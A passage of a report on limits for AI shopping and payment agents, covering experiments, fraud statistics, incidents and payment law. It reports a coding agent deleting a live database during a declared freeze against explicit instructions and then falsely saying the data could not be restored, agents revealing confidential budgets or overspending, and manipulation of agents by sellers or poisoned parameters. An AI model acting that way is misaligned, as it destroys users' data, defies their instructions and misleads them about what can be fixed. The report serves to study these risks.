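In another test, the businesses differed, so a poor choice could leave customers worse off. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

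This gives buyers a second reason to name a few acceptable shops in a mandate. Besides keeping the agent from paying unknown sellers, the list may help it choose well, provided the buyer has picked good shops. But the market was static, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would wait a week for a sale. The nearest evidence comes from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which found that most agents tended to decide quickly rather than gather more information, for example by scrolling down the page. They also seemed to respond more to which product was better on some measure than to how much better it was.

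### Bargaining below the cap

Some agents negotiate the price, which gives them a reason to hide the buyer's price cap from the seller. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models each bargain against a copy of itself over cheap groceries. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller had a minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price. Once the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers.

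Applying the same shares to the camera makes the results easier to compare. If the buyer would pay at most 50 dollars and the seller would accept as little as 20, they have 30 dollars to divide, and an even split gives a price of 35. With GPT-5.5 on both sides, the average shares would give these prices.

| Who knows the other side's limit | Buyer's share of the 30 dollars | Price of the camera |
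|---|---|---|
| Both | 50.1% | 34.97 dollars |
| Only the seller | 59.2% | 32.24 dollars |
| Only the buyer | 33.4% | 39.98 dollars |
| Neither | 44.0% | 36.80 dollars |

In all five models, the better-informed side got less, although game theory predicts that it will get more. Informed agents opened more moderately and conceded more than agents that didn't know the other side's limit, which tended to open with extreme offers. On this evidence, an agent does no harm by telling the seller about the 50-dollar cap.

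A seller's agent can exploit what a buyer's agent reveals. In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent trained to bargain held out for its list price of $34.99 with three buyers. One of them raised its bid from $10.45 to $18, which suggested a larger budget. The seller pressed that buyer up to $32.50 and captured 84.7% of the available gain, compared with 1.5% for the untrained version. This is a single example, but professional sellers have an obvious reason to train their agents the same way.

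A buyer's agent can also reveal its budget without stating it. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, ran 720 conversations in which one copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 shopped for headphones and another sold them. Half of the buyers had a confidential budget. The other half had only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile. The researchers had privately assigned each description an amount between $50 and $500. A third copy of the model read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

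For every extra dollar in the assigned amount, the estimate rose by 1.00 dollar when the buyer had a description and by 0.21 dollars when it had a confidential number. Removing personal details from the transcripts hardly helped. The estimate still rose by 0.93 dollars, because the agent's questions indicated how much the customer could spend. For example, a buyer worried about a 40-dollar difference between two models probably doesn't have 500 dollars to spend.

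The amounts were the researchers' guesses about what such customers would pay, so the experiment shows that the model and the researchers interpreted the descriptions alike. It also didn't measure overpayment, since the seller had fixed prices and could only offer a discount. The result still matters for mandates. AP2 puts the price cap in a document for the payment companies and not the shop, but an agent that says too much about the customer can give the shop much the same information. Telling the agent less about the customer would reduce the leak but also make the agent worse at finding suitable headphones.

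### Over budget, and over the list price

Agents sometimes exceed the spending cap when nothing enforces it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate for 50 real products, from electronics to houses, with five different budgets. The rate of purchases above budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. An enforcement point would have stopped all of these purchases, which occurred only when the budget was below the list price.

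Several of the weaker models paid more than the list price when their budget was 20% above it. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer disclosed it, despite an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way.

Larger budgets also led to smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. Part of this gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw agents with ample budgets treat the cap as a target, accepting an offer as soon as it was within budget even though they were instructed to get the lowest price.

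### How 15 dollars per order adds up

Suppose a small firm's agent orders one ink cartridge a month. The ordinary price is 35 dollars and the cap is 50. The firm receives its cartridges, so only any overpayment counts as a loss, unlike in the earlier worst-case arithmetic. The figures below are this report's own.

| Limits | Most the firm can overpay in a year | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars per order, 12 orders | 12 × 15 = 180 dollars | None |
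| The same, with 450 dollars in total | 9 × 15 = 135 dollars | Nine orders at 50 dollars use up the money, and three months have no cartridge |
| 40 dollars per order, 12 orders | 12 × 5 = 60 dollars | Orders fail if the ordinary price rises above 40 dollars |
| Lowest current price at two named shops, 12 orders | Nothing, if either shop charges 35 dollars | Someone must check both shops' prices |

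Lowering the cap on each order is the simplest remedy, but the firm must know the ordinary price and keep up with changes. The yearly total of 450 dollars protects the firm less than it seems to, because it limits the overpayment to 30 dollars only if all 12 orders go through. An agent that overpays early will run out of money before it has placed them all.

A rule requiring the lowest price would adjust automatically as prices changed. None of AP2's constraints compares one offer with another, so a different system would have to check the rule. PAuth, in which a bank interprets the request, might be able to do so if both shops signed their prices. The firm would also have to specify the product model, as with the camera earlier.

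The experiments suggest that a single sentence would cost the firm far less than the maximum. If one shop called its product a best-seller and charged 12.9% more for it, and GPT-4o chose that product half the time, the firm would overpay by about 27 dollars a year.

Instructions can help with choices that limits can't improve. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" label. Telling them only to ignore position made little difference. An instruction can still fail, as Summer Yue's did, but a bad choice within the cap costs the buyer at most 15 dollars.

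### Whether people choose any better

People, like agents, overpay and favour products at the top of a page or with a badge. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a 1% price rise reduced a product's sales to agents by 1.6% to 2.2%, broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers, but they warn against a close comparison because the studies of people used different designs. Buecheler and colleagues didn't test people either, but they note that agents mostly ignored claims of scarcity, which research on persuasion has found effective on human shoppers.

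Chatbots can also steer people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had participants choose an e-book using either an AI shopping assistant or a search page. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarizes the paper's two experiments on 2,012 people, an assistant that actively promoted sponsored books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar, and the two groups did not differ significantly in that decision, so there is no clear sign that the promotion led people to choose books they valued less. The same could be true of some of the choices that labels changed in the agent experiments.

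The evidence doesn't show that agents shop worse than people, but agents running on the same model may all share a weakness, whereas human shoppers vary. Allouah and colleagues found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others, and that a model update could change which products sold. They also had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent. This made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests, but in one test it raised the product's market share by 23.6 percentage points. A seller who finds such a description can use it on every customer whose agent runs on that model.

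Simulated shops can't show how much buyers lose in practice. Nobody receives the camera the agent chooses, so nobody learns whether it takes good pictures or is easy to return. Assigning labels at random shows how they affect the agent, but it also removes any connection to quality that labels in a real shop may have. The experiments also don't measure how many real sellers charge more because of these effects.

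Anthropic's *Project Deal* came closer to a real market. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of 100 dollars. Some trading channels used only the more capable Opus models, while others mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger models got better prices and that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models also captured more of a deal's value in simulated procurement, and were better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off. Employees trading with colleagues may have been less suspicious than ordinary shoppers, but ordinary shoppers would have just as little evidence of a bad deal, because an overpriced purchase within the spending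 cap produces the same valid receipt as a good one.

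## What fraud figures and incidents show about each parameter

Banks and police count money that reached a criminal, so their records contain a lot about wrong recipients and little about wrong amounts or poor choices. An overpriced purchase with a valid receipt, for example, doesn't appear in fraud statistics. Banks and police also sort losses by type of crime, whereas this report sorts them by parameter. Almost all the figures concern people whom a criminal deceived, not AI agents.

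A deceived person is a reasonable stand-in for a deceived agent. Someone who pays a forged invoice is authorised to pay but uses a false account number, much as the agents did in the parameter-poisoning tests. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* calls this authorised push payment fraud, because the account holder approves the payment. In unauthorised fraud, somebody else makes the payment, for example with stolen card details.

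### The wrong account and the wrong seller

UK Finance, which represents more than 300 banks and other financial firms, recorded £576.4 million of authorised fraud in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), these losses were £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, and the number of cases rose by 25% to 138,345.

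These losses have two causes. In malicious redirection, the payer means to pay a genuine payee, but a criminal gets them to use another account. For example, a home buyer might receive false bank details for the solicitor handling the deposit. In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches the account the payer intended, but its owner never delivers the goods or the investment. Adding up UK Finance's eight types of scam gives these totals, in millions of pounds.

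| Year | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 220.3 | 200.5 |
| 2021 | 284.2 | 298.8 |
| 2022 | 240.5 | 244.6 |
| 2023 | 198.1 | 261.5 |
| 2024 | 160.1 | 323.9 |
| 2025 | 139.3 | 437.2 |

In a redirected payment, the account number can be the only wrong value. For example, a home buyer tricked into sending a deposit to a fraudster's account does owe that amount by that date. A spending cap high enough for the real deposit would also allow the redirected one, but a list of approved account numbers, like AP2's payee constraint, would block it.

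The same list helps less against a dishonest payee. It works if the principal approved only sellers they already knew, but a person who believes in a fake investment fund will probably add it to the list. An agent that may buy from any seller has no such list. The fraud closest to its situation is the purchase scam, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. These scams made up 71% of UK cases in 2025, with an average loss of £671.

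Business accounts bore 68% of the losses from invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or tradesperson and redirects a payment by giving new bank details. UK Finance explains that businesses often make large genuine payments, so a fraudulent one is harder to spot. An agent that pays suppliers would have the same problem if its only safeguard were a check for unusual amounts.

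In the United States, the comparable crime is business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account to obtain a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 such complaints, with losses of 3.05 billion dollars (about 123,000 dollars per complaint), up from 2.77 billion in 2024. Most of the money lost in 2025 was sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

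These are complaints that victims chose to file, so the true total could be higher. The same problem affects figures for ransomware, a crime in which criminals block access to a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI calls its own ransomware figure of 32 million dollars artificially low, partly because some organisations report the attack but no loss.

The European figures give fraud as a share of all payments as well as a total. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, from the EU's banking regulator and central bank, puts fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. The 2024 total was about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, or €2 in every €100,000, and that rate was stable.

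Credit transfers, in which the payer sends money from a bank account, were the largest part of the fraud. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025) reports €2.5 billion of fraudulent transfers, with over half of that amount sent by payers whom fraudsters had manipulated. The EBA and ECB's *Joint report on payment fraud* (2025) gives the resulting losses as €2.2 billion, 16% more than the year before. Account holders bore about 85% of these losses, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

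European banks usually require strong customer authentication, meaning two separate proofs of identity, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone. This seems to work well for cards, as card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require it, though payments abroad may also be riskier for other reasons. The European Banking Authority found a less clear effect for credit transfers, and warns that criminals now get genuine users to authenticate fraudulent payments. EU rules tie each approval to a particular amount and payee, but that doesn't protect a payer who has already accepted the wrong payee.

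UK Finance also records where scams began, which is a rough human equivalent of provenance. In 2025, 66% of cases and 32% of losses started online. A shopping agent reads the same websites and marketplaces. Phone calls and texts accounted for 17% of cases and 28% of losses, and email for 1% of cases but 7% of losses. These figures are based on what victims told their banks, and the origin of 24% of losses is unknown.

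### What a name check can catch

A payee-name check compares the name the payer entered with the name on the account and warns of a mismatch before the money leaves. The largest British banks introduced one, called confirmation of payee, in 2020. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check free of charge for both ordinary and instant transfers. In both systems, the payer can still pay despite the warning.

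The British loss figures are consistent with the check working, but they don't isolate its effect. Losses from redirection rose by 29% in 2021, after the large banks had introduced the check, and then fell every year, to less than half the 2021 peak. Invoice and mandate scams, to which the check is especially well suited, fell from 4,721 cases in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025. But cases in which the criminal posed as the police or the victim's bank fell even faster, from 21,177 to 6,016. UK Finance thinks publicity campaigns and warnings during payment probably caused that decline, and the same measures could have reduced invoice fraud too.

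Malicious payee fraud more than doubled over the same years. A name check doesn't detect a fake shop that uses an account in its own name. UK Finance says people who believe an investment is real are likely to continue regardless of warnings.

For an agent, software could turn the warning into a refusal, so that no payment goes through unless the name matches. Nobody could then click past the warning, but the software would also stop payments to honest firms whose account has a different name from their shop. The check is useful only if the name comes from somewhere the attacker can't write to, either the principal or an earlier, genuine record of the supplier. If the agent copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, the two may match.

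### Permissions with no limit on the amount

Paying an honest supplier too much is usually a mistake or a commercial dispute, so most fraud categories can't record a wrong amount. One case from UK Finance comes close. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering returned to their bank after the company asked for £15,000 more. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the roofers' van outside and arrested two people on suspicion of fraud. The customers had paid the company they meant to pay. A list of approved payees that included the company would have allowed both payments, but a £16,000 budget for the job would have stopped the second.

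Cryptocurrency provides better evidence on free amounts, because the permissions are public. On the Ethereum blockchain, an owner of tokens can approve a program to withdraw up to a stated number of them. The program can then send the tokens to anyone. An unlimited approval fixes who may spend the tokens but leaves the amount, recipient and date free until the owner cancels it.

*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) examined 25.4 million approvals made up to July 2021 and found that about 60% had no limit. The owners may not have wanted this, since all 22 applications that the researchers tested asked for unlimited approval, and only 5 of the 31 applications and wallets let the user change the amount. Some wallets have since begun to ask users for a limit, so the share of unlimited approvals may be lower now.

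Most of the approved programs were presumably honest, so these approvals show only exposure to theft. Such exposure led to losses at BadgerDAO, a cryptocurrency investment service, in December 2021. Thieves altered its website to ask visitors to approve the thieves' own address, then withdrew about 120 million dollars. Limiting each approval to the amount of the intended transaction would have protected the visitor's other tokens, but visitors could have set that limit only by noticing the request and editing it.

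British banks offer something closer to an AP2 mandate. In a variable recurring payment, the customer authorises a company once to take repeated payments, with a maximum for each payment and for each period. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) found less fraud on these than on single immediate payments. The limits may explain little of the difference, because customers have mainly used these payments to move money between their own accounts, where a thief has less to gain.

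### Many payments to one thief

A cap on each payment does little to stop a thief who takes the money in several payments. The averages below are UK Finance's 2025 totals divided by the number of cases and by the number of payments.

| Scam | Payments per case | Average payment | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a company's chief executive | 1.3 | £22,200 | £28,400 |
| Invoice and mandate | 1.6 | £11,100 | £17,900 |
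| Investment | 3.8 | £3,900 | £14,900 |
| Posing as police or bank staff | 3.2 | £2,900 | £9,200 |
| Romance | 9.7 | £640 | £6,200 |
| Advance fee | 3.5 | £700 | £2,400 |
| Posing as another organisation | 1.7 | £1,200 | £2,000 |
| Purchase | 1.5 | £450 | £670 |

In an average romance scam, a cap of £1,000 per payment would block nothing. A budget of £2,000 for that recipient would allow three payments of £640 and block the fourth, which would cut the loss from about £6,200 to £1,900. Real payments would vary, since UK Finance says these criminals usually start with smaller amounts to build trust, but a budget would work just as well because it limits the total.

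A budget is much less useful against fake invoices. Most of the money leaves in one or two large payments, and a company that owes its supplier £11,000 needs a budget of at least that much. So although a budget would save most of a romance scam victim's money, it could let an invoice fraud through completely.

Repetition can also be very fast. The FBI describes account takeovers in which thieves send 50 or more transfers at the same time to accounts at several banks. A budget helps only if all the transfers share one counter, as with the two helpers' payments for the party.

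### How long the money stays within reach

A principal can limit the date of a payment so that a bill isn't paid late. The fraud records suggest that timing can also be used to leave a gap between the order and the moment when the money can no longer be recovered.

The best American evidence comes from an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents in which thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that banks froze $507 million of the $833 million in domestic transfers, or 61%. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves $172 million frozen of $331 million in international transfers, or 52%.

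Most victims will probably do worse than this. The team takes only cases that meet its criteria, and it handled 3,900 incidents, compared with 24,768 complaints about business email compromise alone. Money that has been frozen also still has to be returned to the victim.

Two cases show why hours matter. In August 2025, buyers who were closing on a house sent more than 449,000 dollars to an account named in an email from someone posing as an attorney. When the FBI asked the bank to freeze the account, the full amount was still there. In the other case, a city government office in Oregon sent over 6 million dollars to a fraudulent account. The FBI had asked the account's bank to freeze it a month earlier, after a theft from a home buyer in Missouri. That bank recognised the account and asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the transfer. The FBI chose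 these cases as success stories, so they don't show how often acting quickly works.

British transfers leave much less time. The Faster Payments system usually delivers money within seconds, and it carried 94% of fraudulent authorised payments in 2025 and 80% of their value. This doesn't prove that speed attracts fraud, because most ordinary transfers by British bank customers use the same system. The figures also can't show how much speed hurts recovery, because the £354.3 million that UK Finance reports victims got back, 61% of their losses, combines money recovered from the thief's account with refunds funded by the victim's bank.

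A bank can also create the gap on purpose. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a suspicious outgoing transfer for up to 72 hours. A delay of this length can help catch a forged invoice, because the real supplier or a colleague may notice the new account number. It does far less against investment and romance scams, which victims can take years to recognise. Delaying only payments to new accounts would cover most redirected invoices without making regular bills late. However, an agent would have to plan for the delay, and an urgent first payment to an honest supplier would have to wait or go to a person for approval.

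### Where fraud goes when one route closes

Fraud figures measure what criminals did under the controls in place at the time. If banks protect one parameter well, losses through it will look small, but they might grow again without that protection. Redirection's share of authorised fraud fell from 52% in 2020 to 24% in 2025. That fall is a poor reason to let an agent choose the payee, since the agent might pay through a route without the same name checks and warnings.

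Card fraud shows a similar change in amounts. The average loss per case from remote use of stolen card details fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to stronger authentication, including one-time passcodes, which criminals now trick people into revealing. The total loss hardly changed, going from £432 million to £424 million. A limit can therefore reduce each victim's loss without reducing the total.

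The effect of Britain's refund rules is harder to work out. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims, which gives them a reason to stop suspicious payments. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator found lower fraud losses in the first year. Yet UK Finance's total for 2025 was £92 million higher than for 2024. Both can be true if losses would have grown more without the rules. UK Finance also counts more kinds of payment, and it counts an old investment scam in the year the bank confirms it.

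Some fraud may have moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover, but this can explain only a small part of the £92 million increase in losses. Which?, a British consumer organisation, points to sharp increases in transfers within one bank and transfers abroad. Fraudulent payments within one bank rose from 4,868 to 17,959 in a year, and international ones from 5,983 to 12,312. Together, these two routes account for only £22 million of the increase, while losses through Faster Payments, which the scheme covers for consumers and small firms, rose by £77 million.

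Many victims fall outside the scheme, however. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted about 438,300 claims between October 2024 and March 2026, of which 301,500 were in scope. Anyone who used only the in-scope claims to judge which payments are dangerous would miss nearly a third of the total.

### Bybit: approving a transaction other than the one on the screen

Individual incidents can show in much more detail than a national total which control was missing. But they can't be turned into a rate like the European 0.002%, because nobody reports the payments and commands that went well, so they can't show how often a control fails.

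The largest such case involved people and no AI agent. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. The thieves had altered the web page the signers used so that it displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction the signers approved replaced the program controlling the wallet. The new program gave the thieves control of the wallet, and they emptied it.

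The wallet would carry out any operation with enough valid signatures, so the type of action was free, even though it appeared to the signers that they had fixed every parameter. The page they saw showed one of their own addresses as the recipient and the amount they expected. More signers looking at the same false page would not have helped, but a separate display that described the real transaction in plain words might have, if the signers had read it. A rule on the blockchain that allowed only transfers to Bybit's own addresses and required a longer procedure to replace the wallet's program would also have helped.

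AP2's trusted surface is the same kind of display. AP2 requires that language models be kept out of it, but ordinary code can also falsify a page, as it did at Bybit. A payee constraint that the buyer had already set on a different device would still hold if an attacker altered the page.

### Replit: a freeze with nothing behind it

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent repeatedly, partly in capital letters, to change nothing without his permission. But the agent ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

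The instruction fixed the timing by barring any change during the freeze, and it required approval for each change. But the agent's write access to live systems still let it choose the command, the database and the time. Read-only access during the freeze would have stopped the deletion. Separate databases for development and live use would have limited the damage to test data, and Replit announced afterwards that it would separate them automatically.

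The loss was much smaller than it might have been because a backup existed. Recovery depended on a decision someone had made long before the agent acted, and on Lemkin not taking the agent's word for it. A deleted database can be easier to repair than a payment to a thief or an email sent to the wrong person, because neither of those can be restored from a backup.

### Lobstar Wilde: the wrong number of tokens

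In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, reportedly sent far more tokens than intended. The free parameter that mattered was the amount. A provenance check might have caught the error if someone had stated the intended number, but a maximum for each transfer would have been simpler and would have worked whatever the cause of the mistake.

The wallet or the blockchain would have had to enforce the limit, as with the delegation conditions described earlier, so that the agent's own software couldn't override it. Whether the limit was in dollars or tokens would also have mattered, because a token's value can change between when the owner sets the limit and when the agent pays. A payee list would have helped only if it excluded this recipient. If the owner wanted the agent to send small gifts to strangers, the agent had to be free to choose the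 recipient, which left the amount as the parameter to limit.

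## Legal rules on what an agent may decide and who bears the loss

When no limit stops a bad payment, the law must determine who bears the loss. Lawmakers faced this problem with human agents long before software agents existed, and many of their rules fix some parameters and leave others open. Few of these rules mention AI, so applying them to software often requires analogy.

### What a stockbroker may choose

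Suppose an American client tells a broker to buy 100 shares in one company that day and leaves the timing to the broker. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has a rule for brokers who make decisions on a client's behalf. *3260. Discretionary Accounts* exempts this order because the broker chooses only "the price at which or the time when" to trade "a definite amount of a specified security".

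When a client fixes the company, the number of shares and whether to buy or sell, the broker may choose the price and time. That freedom normally ends at the close of the business day on which the client gives it, unless the client signs and dates a written instruction to extend it. The broker must note on the order ticket that they used this freedom.

If the client lets the broker choose the company or the number of shares, the full rule applies. The client must authorise a named person in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. A manager must promptly approve each order and regularly review the account for trades that are "excessive in size or frequency" given the client's finances. This limit depends on the account's past trades but has no number, so a manager can apply it but software can't until someone supplies a figure. Brokers who misread the rule can expect little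 sympathy, according to BrokeAndBroker, a blog about the securities industry.

The exemption lets the broker choose the price, whereas AP2 lets buyers cap it. If the shares rise from 50 to 55 dollars before the broker buys 100 of them, the client pays 500 dollars more. The exemption probably leaves the price open because listed shares have a public market price and a separate FINRA rule requires brokers to look for the best price reasonably available. A camera shop can charge whatever it likes, so the exemption is a poor model for shopping agents, though it would suit an agent buying a set quantity of something with a public price.

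### One amount and one payee in European law

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, when a payer approves an online payment with strong authentication, the approval must apply to a specific amount and a specific payee. This requirement is called dynamic linking. The payer sees both values, and the bank's system generates a code valid only for them. If someone approves 45 euros to Shop A and an agent changes the amount to 46 euros or the payee to Shop B, the code stops working.

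This rule alone would prevent an agent from picking the shop and price while the buyer is away. But the technical standards that accompany PSD2 let a payer approve a batch of payments together and let banks skip strong authentication in certain cases, and each option divides the parameters differently between buyer and agent.

| Option | Payee | Amount | When the payer must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
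| Batch of payments | Named in advance | Fixed total | Once for the batch |
| Trusted payees | Any on the payer's list | Free | When creating or changing the list |
| Recurring payments | Always the same | Always the same | When setting up the series |
| Small online payments | Free | At most €30 each | After €100 in total or five payments, depending on the bank |

A buyer could put two camera shops on the trusted list and let an agent choose between them, but the list wouldn't cap the price. Banks don't have to offer this option, and they have a reason not to, because if a bank skips strong authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

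A new Payment Services Regulation will replace many of these rules. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but Parliament has yet to vote. According to Finologee, a payment software company, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

The Commission's original 2023 proposal kept dynamic linking. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes the agreed text as refining strong authentication and clarifying when it applies. One clarification matters for agents. A merchant can charge a stored card without a new approval if the merchant triggers the payment, as with a monthly subscription. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent's purchase can't qualify, for three reasons:

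- The customer triggers the payment by asking for the purchase.
- The customer must give the mandate to the merchant, but people usually give it to their agent.
- The exemption covers only payments made without the payer's involvement.

A customer could still give each merchant a standing mandate, approving it once with strong authentication. That would work for a regular grocer but not when the agent searches unfamiliar shops. Berryman is a payments practitioner, and no court has tested this reading of the text, which isn't yet law.

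### Refunds when the amount was unknown

PSD2 also protects people who approve a payment before knowing the exact amount. For example, a driver might let a car-hire company charge their card for fuel at the end of the rental. The driver can get the money back if the approval didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, their contract and the circumstances. They have eight weeks to ask, and the bank then has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal. For direct debits in euros, customers can get a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason.

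This right may not help much when an agent makes the payment. It applies only to payments initiated by or through the payee, which can include card payments but not a bank transfer ordered by the payer's agent. A high spending cap could also weaken a claim. If the buyer signed a mandate for up to 80 dollars, the bank could argue that the buyer should have expected to pay 80.

The Commission's 2023 proposal would have extended the no-questions refund to payments that merchants initiate, but if Berryman is right, agent purchases aren't merchant-initiated. The agreed text does add a refund, subject to conditions, for consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank. According to Mondaq, a bank that fails to check the payee's name may have to refund the payer.

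### Repeated payments with a ceiling

Under Britain's variable recurring payments, the customer's consent limits the amount per payment and per period. It normally also names the receiving account and can have an end date. The bank checks each later payment against all of these limits.

UK law allows a customer to consent to a series of payments in advance, so a payment within the agreed limits counts as authorised even if the customer didn't see it beforehand. If the maximum is £50, a £70 payment is outside that consent. Because the receiving account is usually fixed, these payments suit an agent that manages bills or savings more than one that compares shops.

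US law uses notice instead of a mandatory cap. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a customer can authorise regular payments of varying amounts. If a payment differs from the previous one or from the agreed amount, the customer must receive written notice at least ten days before it. They can choose to receive notice only when the amount falls outside a specified range. This is much like letting an agent pay bills of 40 to 60 dollars on its own and asking to be told about any others. Ten days gives the customer time to stop a wrong payment, but it is far too long to wait for most shopping.

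### When an American agent exceeds its instructions

Regulation E generally limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if another person makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The limit does not apply if the consumer gave that person the card or login. For example, under the official commentary, a consumer whose relative or co-worker spends more than allowed is "fully liable" until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

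If someone gives an agent their debit card and tells it to spend at most 50 dollars, and it spends 700, the consumer probably bears the loss under this rule. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't clearly count as one. But the bank could argue that the consumer gave the card to the company behind the agent, or that the agent is merely a tool the consumer used to pay. Either would be a good argument for refusing a refund.

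A signed mandate might help the consumer if the bank had received it, because the consumer could argue that the bank knew from the start that payments above 50 dollars weren't authorised. However, the commentary describes a customer who withdraws someone's permission altogether, rather than one who sets a limit in advance.

Credit card rules also hold cardholders responsible when someone they gave the card to exceeds the authority they were given. But cardholders can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed, which gives them more protection against a dishonest shop. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that credit and debit cards offer different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

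Businesses can get better protection by giving their bank a written limit. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted for wire transfers and similar payments, lets a bank hold a business responsible for a payment the business didn't authorise if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. The bank must also have obeyed any written restriction from the customer that it had accepted and had time to apply. If a company restricts its agent to ten suppliers and the bank accepts that list, the bank could therefore bear the loss from an unauthorised payment to anyone else.

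Under the law of agency, an agent can bind a principal by acting within their actual authority. An agent can also bind the principal through apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other party to reasonably believe the agent may act. If a company regularly sends an employee to buy cameras but secretly limits them to 50 dollars, the shop can usually enforce a 70-dollar sale, though usually not if it knew about the limit. The company can also become bound by approving the purchase afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping the camera.

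The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of this law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. On this view, the user bears the consequences of a malfunction much as they would with any other tool. A buyer who wants to rely on a limit should therefore make sure that the seller or the bank knows about it. AP2 doesn't show the shop the price cap, so the buyer has to make sure the bank or wallet has it.

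### A broken limit, a wrong limit and a bad choice

Suppose a buyer wants to spend at most 50 dollars on a camera. The table shows the likely starting position when something goes wrong.

| What happens | US debit card | EU or UK bank payment | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the 50-dollar limit and pays 70 | The buyer probably bears the loss if only the agent knew the limit | The bank must refund the buyer if the payment was unauthorised | A claim against whoever failed to enforce the limit |
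| The limit was set at 80 dollars by mistake, and the agent pays 80 | Authorised | Authorised, with a possible refund for an unexpected amount | A claim against whoever caused the mistake |
| The agent pays 49 dollars for a poor camera | Authorised | Authorised | Returning the camera |

The hardest case in Europe is an agent that exceeds the customer's spending limit. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record of the correct password or code isn't necessarily enough. It must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But if the customer set a 50-dollar cap, gave the agent their login, and the agent approved 70 dollars, the bank would see a normal approval. It could argue that sharing the login was grossly negligent, which can leave the customer with the whole loss. The customer would have a much stronger case if the bank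 had recorded the cap and ignored it.

The buyer usually bears the loss from a wrong limit unless they can show that someone else caused the error. In the attack that raised a $50 request to $80, the buyer might have a claim against the merchant for misleading the agent. They would need a record of the original request, because the signed mandate contains only the higher figure.

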